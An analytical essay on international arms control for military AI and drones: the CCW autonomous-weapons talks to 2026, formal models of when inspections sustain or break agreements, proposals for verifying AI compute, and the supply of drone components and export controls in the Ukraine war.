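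The September version was weaker. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "fundamental changes" at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. France thought the text still distinguished between bans and regulations but listed several gaps, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission. The United States agreed that the group needed more time to decide when and how states should review modifications.

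The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) was more critical, saying that the group had only confirmed general principles of the laws of war and that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had been dropped despite wide support. The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. France's description and the ICRC's are compatible, because the bans that remained mostly repeat law that already applies to every weapon. Some of the missing parts concern software that changes after a government has approved it, and these parts are also the hardest for an outsider to check.

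### Checking a software setting

An armed drone that waits for its operator to approve a target may have the same camera, processor and explosive as one that doesn't, and differ only in one setting. An inspector would learn little from examining the hardware, and could learn from the code only how the drone worked that day, because its owner could install an update afterward. Strikes by the two drones look the same from the ground. If a drone finds and hits a moving vehicle after jamming cuts its radio link, it was probably steering itself, but its operator may have chosen the vehicle before the link failed.

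In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed, in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, that armies record what the operator saw and did in each attack. The army would keep the record secret but could give an international body a digital fingerprint of it, a short code calculated from the whole file. If investigators later asked about a particular strike, the army would hand over the record, and they would recalculate the code and compare it with the original. Changing even one second of the video would produce a different code, so investigators could tell if the army had edited the record.

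The fingerprint cannot show that the original record was true, and an army could leave a strike out. The log also shows only that somebody pressed a button, not that they made a judgement. Timestamps would help a little. If one operator approved 180 targets in an hour, an average of 20 seconds each, investigators could reasonably doubt that the operator had checked them. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* says that in early 2026 some participants in the talks wanted to restore earlier language on traceability, predictability and reliability.

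Another remedy is legal review, in which a government's own lawyers decide before deployment whether a weapon can comply with the law. Many states already have this duty under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The December draft would have extended it to software changes that significantly affected how a weapon chose and attacked targets. These reviews can be useful to a conscientious government, but its rivals would have to take its word for the results. Governments seldom publish them, and the draft only encouraged states to exchange their review practices, "bearing in mind national security considerations" and commercial secrets.

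Some limits would be easier to verify. If a government publicly confined its autonomous weapons to attacking ships in a named stretch of sea, wreckage from one of them in a town would be evidence of a violation. In war, though, few commanders would want to announce such a boundary.

### The Geneva mandate for 2027 and 2028

In November 2026 the convention's parties had to decide what to do with the experts' text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding protocol within a year. They argued that governments should settle the remaining disputes during negotiations instead of repeating the same discussion.

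The United States wanted a non-binding document, which governments could adopt without waiting for ratification and revise as technology changed. The United States said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians. Russia also saw humanitarian advantages in autonomous weapons, according to the United Nations transcript, and considered existing law sufficient. It accepted that humans should control the weapons but wanted each state to decide how.

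China's position was less clear. It supported developing rules under the convention and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. Since 2018 it has said that the weapons it has in mind, among other features, cannot be stopped once started and evolve by learning. Few armies would want a weapon they could not stop, so a ban based on this definition would do little to restrict China.

On 29 October, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the convention's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. The majority for a treaty was smaller than the 163 votes in favour, because an "instrument" need not be binding. During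 the November conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, according to the legal news site Jurist.

Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a compromise with an extra year of negotiations. The table compares the proposals with the decision.

| | Document | Deadline | Meeting days |
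|---|---|---|---|
| Group of seven | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The convention's parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. Russia held up the agenda on the first day and later rejected the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). In the early hours of 21 November, the parties settled on "elaborate" instead.

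The mandate requires the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without prejudging its nature, that sets out which principles and requirements of the laws of war apply to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should carry them out. The experts will also consider whether states need to write down existing law more precisely or develop it further. Their report to the parties' 2028 meeting must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol. In 2027 the group meets from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September.

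The conference president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that the work should establish which weapons the law forbids and which it allows under regulation (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Campaigners called it watered-down. The mandate goes further than the 2023 one because the experts must now write the instrument itself, not just its elements. But they need consensus again in 2028, so the United States or Russia can still stop a binding protocol.

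Supporters of a treaty could leave the convention and negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. South Africa wants binding negotiations but warned in September against moving the talks. A treaty without the main military powers might also do little for countries that feel threatened by them. 日本時事新聞 makes this point about Japan, whose weapons would be limited while those of China, Russia and North Korea would not.

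### Voluntary declarations on military AI

Governments have also made political promises about military AI, which do not require a treaty or consensus. The United States launched its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not. Endorsing states promised to carry out legal reviews, train operators, test systems for their intended uses, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An early version included a commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that principle outside the declaration in November 2024.

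A series of international conferences produced similar statements. At The Hague in 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, supported a general call for responsible use. In Seoul the next year, about as many endorsed a more detailed document, but China did not. At the third conference, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not.

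None of these declarations includes inspections or penalties. Several robot makers made the same sort of promise in 2022, when they pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots. The American declaration largely matched what the Pentagon already required of its own forces, so American compliance would be little evidence of its influence. The declaration may have mattered more to smaller armies with no policy of their own, because it gave them a list of tests and safeguards to copy.

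### Whether unverified rules change behaviour

One argument for rules without verification is that weak agreements can lead to stronger ones. Project Ploughshares notes that the ban on anti-personnel mines followed a weak 1980 protocol that most people at first considered a failure. Armies that had considered mines indispensable later gave them up. Rules can also work through ordinary military procedures. Once a government has accepted a rule, its lawyers can object to a weapon, its engineers have a standard to test against, and its allies can refuse to take part in an operation that breaks the rule.

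One argument against such rules is that they bind only governments that would have behaved that way anyway. The 2015 cyber norms did not protect Ukraine's power grid. Countries can also abandon sincere commitments when they feel threatened. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the mine ban treaty because they feared a Russian attack. However, they gave the required notice instead of laying mines in secret, so the treaty still affected how they acted.

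A simple game that Dickow and colleagues describe helps to explain when restraint can last. Two states each choose every year whether to arm, and the numbers rank the outcomes for each of them:

- Both hold back: 2 each.
- Both arm: 1 each.
- Only one arms: 3 for that state and 0 for the other.

If we treat the numbers as yearly scores, a state that cheats secretly gains 1 point a year. Once its rival notices and arms too, the cheat loses 1 point a year, because it scores 1 instead of 2. It therefore takes a year of retaliation to cancel out each year of undetected cheating, or five years to cancel out five. Debris from a satellite test is visible within hours, so a state would gain very little by cheating. Governments have taken months to years to say who carried out cyberattacks. A forbidden setting in a drone might stay secret for an entire war.

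Faster detection helps only if both states would rather hold back together than arm together. In a variation that Dickow and colleagues call deadlock, each state scores 2 if both arm and 1 if both hold back, so even perfect inspection would not produce an agreement. They think the United States and the Soviet Union were in this position over missile defence until the mid-1960s. Scientists then persuaded the American government, and later the Soviet government, that a race to build defences would make both countries less safe. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences.

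Dickow and colleagues thought preventive limits on robotic weapons were feasible, but only if the leading states learned more about the drawbacks of competing. Eleven years later in Geneva, the United States and Russia were still emphasising the weapons' benefits.

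## 2019 to 2023: a theory of why some dual-use technologies can be controlled

In most of the failed negotiations of the past century, governments distrusted each other, feared each other's inspectors and argued over a technology that was hard to classify, so it is difficult to tell which obstacle mattered most. Two academic studies try to separate them. In 2019, Coe and Vaynman published a mathematical model of when inspections can save or ruin an arms control agreement. In 2023, Vaynman and Volpe used the same reasoning to predict which dual-use technologies states can control, and compared their predictions with the history of 24 weapons technologies.

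### The bargaining model

Both sides in an arms race spend money they could save by agreeing to keep their arms at current levels. The lack of such agreements is usually explained by each government's fear that the other would cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete, because a government that wanted to prove its honesty could let the other side inspect it. They built their model to find out why governments so often refuse inspections.

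In the model, two states, A and B, divide something they both want, such as influence over a region. It is worth 1 in total in each round, and for simplicity we can treat a round as a year. B might build new weapons, and A wants to know whether it is trying. Each year goes as follows:

1. A offers B a share or takes costly action against it, such as an invasion, sanctions or a military build-up. Costly action ends the game.
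2. B decides whether to admit monitors, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.
3. If B accepts, it decides whether to try to arm. An attempt costs money and may fail, but B can try again the next year. If the attempt succeeds, everyone finds out at once.
4. A receives information about whether B tried. A can miss an attempt but never gets a false alarm.

Only B can arm in this version, but Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main results also hold when both states can.

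Without an agreement, B tries to arm. It keeps monitors out because what they learned could help A in a conflict, not to hide the attempt, which A already expects.

Under an agreement, B stays unarmed and A gives it a larger share in return. If A catches B cheating, B loses the larger share. An agreement without inspections is possible if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

- δ (delta) is the weight each state gives to the future. At 0.95, a gain next year is worth 95 percent of the same gain today.
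- λ (lambda) is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within the year.
- τ (tau) is the chance that A's own spies and satellites detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the total value that the agreement saves by avoiding arming and conflict.
- k is what one attempt costs B.
- W is what B can expect from a conflict once it has the new weapons.
- V is what B can expect if the agreement collapses before then.

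The right side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the chance of gaining W − V, less the cost of trying. The left side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating. A can offer B a reward of up to S for complying. B loses that reward if B succeeds in arming, since success is public, or if B fails and A detects the attempt.

If δ is 0.95, λ is 0.1, k is 0.05, S is 1 and W − V is 5, the right side is −0.05 + 0.475, or 0.425, and the left side is 0.095 + 0.855τ. The agreement can hold only if τ is at least about 0.39. A can therefore miss six attempts in ten and still deter B, because B has more to lose than to gain.

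The detection rate A needs depends heavily on how quickly B can arm. If λ doubles to 0.2, A has to detect about 93 percent of attempts. A state that can convert civilian equipment quickly is therefore much harder to deter, even if its rival's satellites are just as good. The required rate also depends on the size of the military gain, and if W − V is 3 instead of 5, detecting about 16 percent of attempts is enough. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because one extra weapon changes the balance less.

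The assumption that A never gets a false alarm suits missiles better than drones. Coe and Vaynman say that a few false alarms would not change their results much, but that more would make an agreement harder to sustain, since B may be punished even when it complies. If most alarms involve innocent drone owners, the detection rate that the formula requires is too optimistic.

### How inspections can destroy the bargain

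Suppose A's spies and satellites detect only 20 percent of B's attempts to arm secretly, which is too few to sustain an agreement. B could admit inspectors to raise the figure. If the inspectors learned only whether B was arming, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because B would lose nothing by being open and both would save the cost of an arms race.

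Real inspectors also see runways, guard posts and empty storerooms, and A could use this information in a war. An agreement with inspections therefore has to meet a second condition:

1 + δWₒ − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Wₒ is what A can expect from a conflict after its inspectors have been inside B. The right side is the value of everything in dispute, now and in the future, which is 20 when δ is 0.95. The 1 on the left is the current year's value, which the states have already split by the time B can cheat.

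To continue the example, suppose that before any inspections A could expect 17 from a conflict and B could expect 2, or 7 with the new weapons. These figures match the earlier assumptions that conflict wastes 1 of the 20 and that the new weapons are worth an extra 5 to B. The second condition then holds only if Wₒ is no more than about 17.55, so an agreement becomes impossible if inspections improve A's prospects in a conflict by more than about 3 percent.

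If inspections raised what A could expect from attacking to 18, A would want at least that much from any agreement. B would want at least 2.45, which it could expect from expelling the inspectors and trying to arm. These demands add up to more than 20, so no division satisfies both states. Better detection doesn't help. In this example the inspectors would have to catch about half of B's attempts to arm, but the agreement would fail even if they caught 60 percent.

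This is the transparency–security trade-off in mathematical form. Its severity depends partly on what the agreement restricts. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing bomb material with a ban on turning it into bombs. Production takes place in a few large plants, but workers could assemble a bomb quickly at any of many military bases, so inspectors would need to see far more to verify the second ban. The severity also depends on the country, because inspections reveal less new information about one with a free press and privately owned factories than about one where the army runs the factories and the government hides its economic problems.

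### Iraq, missiles and Iran

Coe and Vaynman test the model on the arms talks of the 1920s and 1930s, the Cold War, and Iraq between the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 American invasion. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing inspectors anyway, and many American officials took this as proof that it had something to hide.

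Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein mainly feared being overthrown. During the inspections, the United States was helping his domestic opponents. The CIA had placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to contact plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived there. The security service responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also protected him. Almost all the obstruction took place at sites of this kind. In recordings captured after the invasion, Saddam and his officials discuss whether accepting the latest request would endanger the regime.

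American intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. They had little direct evidence either way, and Coe and Vaynman note that they presumed this almost entirely from Iraq's past behaviour.

The recordings and the pattern of obstruction are good evidence that Saddam feared the inspectors would spy on him. Coe and Vaynman's further claim that the war would have been avoided without the trade-off is doubtful. Inspectors returned in November 2002, entered a presidential palace the next month and found no stockpiles of banned weapons, but the United States still invaded in March 2003. Many American officials also wanted Saddam gone for other reasons, and it isn't clear that any amount of access would have satisfied them.

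The two sides got around the trade-off in the talks that led to the INF Treaty. In the first round (1980 to 1983), the United States proposed inspections anywhere, at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept such inspections at their own sites either. In the second round (1985 to 1987), the Americans asked for access to only one missile factory. They also designed a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving the factory without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders, meanwhile, had concluded that their generals opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence.

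The missiles had changed little between the two rounds, so the severity of the trade-off depended on how the negotiators designed the inspections and what political leaders believed about their own armed forces, as well as on the technology.

Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that could ease the trade-off: a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying, better satellites and sensors, and more open societies. Iraq shows the weakness of a neutral inspectorate, since the CIA infiltrated the inspections there even though the inspectors worked for the United Nations.

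They also use the model to explain the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of nuclear plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They judged that monitoring the plants posed little risk to Iran, while visits to the bases could help an enemy choose targets. Israel and the United States bombed the plants in June 2025. Both countries already knew where the main plants were, so inspections may not have helped them much. But other governments may now be less willing to believe that inspections of civilian sites are safe.

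### Which technologies make the trade-off worse

In the model, detection and the risk from openness are given. Vaynman and Volpe use distinguishability and integration to try to explain why both differ between technologies.

In the theory, distinguishability depends on an item's appearance, how it is developed, where armed forces keep it and how fast someone could convert it. When distinguishability is poor, spies and satellites miss more, which lowers τ in the model.

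Integration depends on how many different tasks a technology performs and how cheap it is to make another unit. Vaynman and Volpe rate military and civilian integration separately, but care most about the military side. Even an inspection of a civilian drone factory could show how many military drones the country could build in a war and which factories an enemy should bomb first. High integration therefore raises Wₒ.

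Vaynman and Volpe rate each technology low or high on each of the two measures, which produces four groups. If a rating changed over time, they split the technology into separate episodes, so the 24 technologies give 29 episodes.

| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Prediction | Episodes | Examples | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | Best prospects | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970, spacecraft before 1970 | Agreements on both |
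| Hard to tell apart | Low | Possible with intrusive inspections | 6 | Nuclear technology, chemicals, long-range rockets before 1970 | Agreements on three |
| Easy to tell apart | High | Possible with few or no inspections | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many agreements, some imposed on defeated countries |
| Hard to tell apart | High | Worst prospects | 5 | Drones since 2006, cyber weapons | One agreement, without inspectors |

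Nuclear safeguards fit the second row, since they are intrusive but reveal little about the rest of the army. In the third row, states often relied on their own intelligence, as the naval powers did in 1922. When they needed inspections, they restricted them. The 1953 Korean armistice provided for inspectors to count weapons only at named ports of entry. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited where inspectors could go and how long they could stay.

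### Long-range missiles, 1964 and 1972

Long-range rockets are useful evidence because the United States and the Soviet Union failed to limit them in 1964 but succeeded in 1972. In 1964, the United States proposed a freeze on missile numbers and wanted to inspect space-launch sites as well as missile sites, but the Soviet Union refused.

Vaynman and Volpe attribute the change to space rockets and missiles becoming easier to tell apart. Their evidence comes from American intelligence reports. By 1962 analysts had found the main Soviet space facilities, but they reported that the space and missile programmes shared rockets and launch sites. By 1971, with the missiles in silos, analysts could distinguish the two programmes, and the United States no longer asked for inspections.

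Coe and Vaynman had given a different explanation in 2019, although Vaynman worked on both studies. They credited better spy satellites, which let each side count the other's missiles without inspectors. Both explanations amount to a higher τ, so the model can't be used to choose between them. The intelligence reports support the later explanation, since finding the launch sites in 1962 had not been enough. But satellites also improved greatly between 1964 and 1972, and one pair of negotiations is too little evidence to tell how much each change contributed.

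There is a political explanation as well. In 1964 the United States had far more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union, and a freeze would have preserved its lead. By 1972 the two countries were roughly equal. Vaynman and Volpe accept that equality made limits more attractive, but argue that it doesn't explain the dispute over inspections. The missile balance could explain part of that dispute, because a government that dislikes a proposal can easily find an excuse to reject the inspections that come with it.

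### The dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe call the group with the worst prospects the "dead zone". It contains drones since 2006, cyber weapons since 1969, biotechnology since 1953, motor vehicles since 1885, and spacecraft since 1970, the period of the failed talks on anti-satellite weapons. These technologies require the most intrusive inspections, and inspecting them also reveals the most. In the model, the minimum openness that one state needs rises while the maximum that the other can accept falls.

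Motor vehicles are a familiar example. Soldiers can bolt a machine gun to a pickup truck in an afternoon, and both armies and civilians use trucks for almost everything. An inspector counting the trucks available for fighting would have to look at every depot and farm, and would learn how the army moves its supplies.

In principle, states could avoid this problem by banning a whole technology. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers between the wars could have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones. Violations would have been easy to spot, but every country would have lost its lorries and tractors. For a technology with many civilian uses, a total ban would usually do more harm than the arms race.

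Earlier drones are among the 16 episodes in which states could tell military from civilian equipment. Drones moved into the dead zone as commercial competition made small ones cheap and useful for many jobs. Reclassifying drones this way makes sense for quadcopters, but less so for large armed drones such as the Predator.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe advise states to manage behaviour instead of limiting capabilities. The pledge on anti-satellite tests and the UN's cyber norms take this approach. They acknowledge its main drawback, which is that a state can respond only after the damage is done.

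### Weaknesses in the evidence

The ratings require a lot of judgement. Vaynman and Volpe published a codebook and a case study for each technology, so readers can check their reasoning, but changing one rating can matter when a group has only two or five episodes.

Chemicals and biology show how much depends on these choices. Vaynman and Volpe describe both as technologies whose weapons have a narrow military role but whose civilian counterparts are widespread. Yet they classify chemicals as having low integration and put modern biotechnology in the dead zone. The difference may be reasonable, since armies also use biotechnology for vaccines and medicine. But it happens to match the outcomes, because the chemical treaty has inspectors and the biological one does not. If chemicals belonged in the dead zone, the most intrusive multilateral inspection system outside the nuclear field would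 exist where the theory predicts one is least likely.

Some predictions are also hard to disprove. Vaynman and Volpe expect modest prospects for the two middle groups, so both the nuclear agreements and the failed missile freeze of 1964 fit the theory. Even the Biological Weapons Convention, the one agreement in the dead zone, counts as support because it has no means of verification. The theory is more convincing about the kind of monitoring states accept than about whether they sign an agreement.

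Vaynman and Volpe say that five of the 29 episodes provide little evidence for or against their theory. Three involve limits imposed on defeated countries, which had no real choice. The other two involve early firearms and recent hypersonic vehicles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. In both cases, governments had other reasons not to want an agreement.

Rivalry and power could also explain many of the outcomes, and Vaynman and Volpe don't deny this. They claim only that technology makes agreement easier or harder when other conditions stay the same, which has rarely happened in history.

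### Why the verdict on AI is an extrapolation

Vaynman and Volpe expect international limits on military AI to fail. They think military and civilian systems will look alike, with the differences hidden in code. They also think armies and companies will use AI for so many purposes that no government will want to let a rival inspect its systems. Their prediction is plausible, but it doesn't come from their data.

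The dataset includes only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. It leaves out components, technologies that improve weapons, support equipment and methods of production. AI mostly belongs in the excluded categories, although some cyber weapons and drones in the dataset may use it. An illustrative table in the appendix rates electricity, satellite navigation, 3D printing and semiconductors as low in distinguishability and high in integration, which would put them all in the dead zone.

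Vaynman and Volpe were cautious in excluding technologies such as electricity. None of these technologies has a treaty, so including them would have made the theory look stronger, but Vaynman and Volpe thought this misleading because states had little reason to limit them anyway. A treaty on electricity, for example, would make both sides poorer without making either much safer.

However, the appendix also counts multilateral export controls as arms control agreements. CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement both restricted exports of high-performance computers, one of the excluded technologies. Supplier countries have therefore cooperated on a technology that the theory would put in the dead zone. But they were restricting their customers, not each other, so the transparency–security trade-off hardly arose.

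By Vaynman and Volpe's own reasoning, the prediction about AI also depends on what an agreement would cover. Inspectors enforcing a limit on "military AI" would have to find it inside ordinary software, whereas for a limit on the largest computing projects they would have to find big buildings that use a lot of electricity.

### Later arguments about computing and politics

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes this distinction about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It accepts that agreements on AI in general are unlikely to work, but argues that a project to build superintelligence would need enormous data centres, which satellites could see, and that the economy would not yet depend on a system that nobody had built. Superintelligence would therefore be distinguishable and poorly integrated.

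The paper also disputes how tempting cheating would be. In its example, two states score 10 each if neither tries to build superintelligence and 1 each if both do. If a state that races alone scores 2 and leaves its rival with 0, holding back is the better choice for any state that thinks its rival is at least 11 percent likely to hold back too. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, W − V is small, so fairly weak monitoring would be enough. This conclusion depends on the scores, which assume that even the winner of the race would probably regret it. A government that expected to control the system and dominate its rivals would score the outcomes very differently.

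In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) is less confident about the data centres. The same chips may train a commercial model, analyse intelligence and work on a military project, so an inspector who checks one use may learn about the others. Records of chip use could also reveal how fast a country could mobilise its computing power. More efficient training methods might let a developer reach a dangerous capability while staying below an agreed limit on computing.

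Daley also questions whether better monitoring technology always helps. AI can detect suspicious activity in satellite images and power records, but it can also infer secrets from the same data. A government that fears this will share less, which leaves its rival with more doubts and more reason to demand access. In the model, better analysis raises both τ and Wₒ, so agreement may become less likely even as detection improves.

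Daley's remedy is what he calls filterability. Inspectors should learn only whether the inspected state is complying, and that state should be able to check what they collected and kept. Covers on warheads do this for missiles. Daley considers filterability unproven for large computing projects that a hostile government is trying to hide.

States could also change the conditions the theory takes as given. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from other data centres and from sensitive military sites, so that inspections would reveal less information unrelated to the agreement. Moving missiles into silos had a similar effect in the 1960s, though the superpowers did it to protect the missiles. For AI, governments and companies would have to pay for the separation before knowing whether a treaty would follow.

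Daley adds a political objection to the idea that the technology sets the required level of detection. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could estimate how often they might mistake an explosion for an earthquake, but they couldn't say how much risk a government should accept. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

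Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), focuses more on politics. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that rivals are more likely to reach one when a change of leader, an election or public unrest makes one side less sure of the other's intentions.

Uncertainty can make a government more willing to sign an agreement, even though it usually makes people more cautious. Suppose a government has been 90 percent sure that its rival would cheat on any agreement, and the estimate falls to 60 percent when a new leader takes over there. The government still expects cheating, but an agreement now has a reasonable chance of working, so it may take the risk if it gets intensive inspections. Vaynman calls this pathway "risking". Friendlier states that have been restraining themselves informally may instead become less sure of each other. They may then hedge by writing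 the arrangement down and adding light monitoring, such as regular reports.

Vaynman tests the idea with statistics and with case studies that include the INF Treaty. In late 1986, Soviet advisers were trying to work out what Reagan's falling popularity meant for American policy. The following September, Reagan's own advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to keep their promises. Three months later, the two sides signed the treaty, which included intrusive inspections.

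The book complements the 2023 study, which leaves politics aside. A change of leaders may give rivals a reason to negotiate, but the technology still affects which inspections they can accept. Rivals who expect each other to cheat need intensive monitoring, which they are least likely to get in the dead zone. A new leader in Moscow or Washington may therefore do less to help reach an agreement on small drones or software than one did for missiles in 1987.

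## 2022 to 2026: commercial drones in the war in Ukraine

No treaty limits small drones, which Vaynman and Volpe class among the technologies hardest to control. But since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, companies and governments have tried most of the alternatives to a treaty. The largest drone maker stopped selling to Russia and Ukraine, Western governments banned exports of parts to Russia, and China began to require licences for more drones and components. These measures have raised the price Russia pays for some parts, but both armies now use far more drones than they did in 2022.

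### Hobby parts in military drones

Most of the drones in this war are small first-person-view (FPV) quadcopters, which a pilot flies by watching live video from a camera on the front. The design comes from drone racing. Each drone has four electric motors with speed controllers, a lithium battery, a radio, a camera and a flight controller, a small circuit board that keeps the drone level. A farm drone that sprays crops has much the same parts in larger sizes.

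Many flight controllers run open-source software that anyone can download. Hobbyists started one such program, ArduPilot, for model aircraft, and Ukraine used it in June 2025 to attack Russian airbases. Export licensing rules generally exempt published code, so a government would have few legal means of keeping ArduPilot from an army.

Larger drones use hobby parts too. In July 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence took apart a new Russian drone that can scout, act as a decoy or carry a 15 kg warhead. TWZ's *New Russian Drone Made Completely Of Chinese Components* reported that nearly half of its parts, including the autopilot, came from one Chinese company, CUAV Technology. EurAsian Times listed other brands familiar to model-aircraft builders, such as KST, which made the small motors that move the control surfaces, and DLE, which made the engine. It noted that nobody had independently verified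 the findings.

### How many drones each side makes

In July 2026 Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and wanted to reach 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Most are FPV drones. *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, a Ukrainian news report by РБК-Україна, estimates their output at 8 to 9 million for 2026.

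Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reported that deliveries to the ministry's procurement agency were almost 3.7 times those in the same period of 2025. That is an increase of about 270 percent, not the 370 percent in the title, and it covers one agency's purchases rather than national production.

Most of the figures for Russia come from Ukraine, which has reasons both to exaggerate the threat and to play down its enemy's success. In mid-2025 Ukrainian intelligence said that Russia planned to make about 2 million FPV drones that year. For long-range attack drones, *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026) cites a Ukrainian intelligence estimate of more than 100,000 ordered for 2026. That fits with the 11,000 strike drones, or about 355 a day, that Russia reportedly planned to make in August (TechRadar, *Ukraine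 claims it found over 5,000 foreign-made components*, 2026). Ukraine was making about 300 long-range drones a day that month and planned to reach 1,000 (Militarnyi, *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia*, 2026).

Civilian production is smaller than this. Chinese companies delivered a little over 3 million civilian drones in 2023, according to Chinese official figures, and DroneXL's *China vs. Ukraine* (2026) cites an estimate that China makes 70 to 80 percent of the world's commercial drones. If these figures are roughly right, Ukraine now makes more drones for war in a year than the world made for civilians in 2023. An inspector in Ukraine would therefore find a few harmless drones among many armed ones, the reverse of the usual problem. The comparison overstates the military share of drones in use a little, since an FPV drone usually flies one attack and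 a camera drone lasts for years.

A government could not restrict the supply of lithium-ion batteries for drones without also restricting cars. The world makes more than 1,000 gigawatt-hours of these batteries a year, mostly for cars. If each of Ukraine's 10 million drones carried a 150 watt-hour battery, together they would need 1.5 gigawatt-hours, or about 0.15 percent of that output.

### A sales halt and a shared list

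DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's camera drones, suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine on 26 April 2022. It said it did not want anyone to use its products in combat. Soldiers and volunteers kept buying its drones from shops and resellers in other countries, and DJI could not control a drone once a shop had sold it. In November 2023, the Ukrainian prime minister, Denys Shmyhal, said that Ukraine was buying about 60 percent of the world's production of DJI's Mavic drones. Even if he exaggerated, the suspension had clearly not cut off Ukraine's supply.

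Western governments concentrated on parts. The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan drew up a shared list of high-priority items, based largely on what investigators had found in Russian weapons. The list has 50 customs codes in four tiers, with computer chips in the first and machine tools in the last. Customs codes are convenient because border officials and banks already use them, but each code is broad, and the chips in a drone may share one with the chips in a washing machine. Since March 2024 the European Union has also required many exporters of these goods to include a contract clause forbidding resale to Russia.

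CoCom, the Cold War group of Western suppliers, included nearly every country that could make the best machine tools. China makes many of the parts on the new list, or close substitutes for them, but is not among the governments behind it.

### China's licences

China has controlled exports of some drones since 2002. On 31 July 2023, its commerce ministry (商务部) issued *关于对无人机相关物项实施出口管制的公告* (2023), which extended the controls to several drone parts from 1 September. These included engines above 16 kilowatts, infrared cameras, lasers that mark targets, and radios with a range above 50 km. The notice covered these parts only if they were made for drones that met an earlier threshold, so a spare motor for a hobby drone did not need a licence.

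A second notice put temporary controls on some consumer drones, and China forbade the export of any other civilian drone for military purposes. CCPIT's *Commerce Ministry clarifies scope of drone export controls* (2023) quotes an official who said the controls "are not a ban on exports". DJI promised to comply. A year later, according to Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry adjusts UAV export controls* (2024), the commerce ministry lifted the temporary controls, added precise motion sensors to the control list and kept the ban on exports for military use.

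China's Ministry of Commerce revised the thresholds again on 19 October 2026 in Announcement No. 49, effective 18 November. The table compares some of the new thresholds with rough values for an FPV attack drone.

| Item | China requires a licence for | Typical FPV drone |
|---|---|---|
| Whole drone | Flights beyond the operator's sight, with an endurance of 3 hours, or of 30 minutes if it can also fly in gusts of 46 km/h | 10 to 20 minutes |
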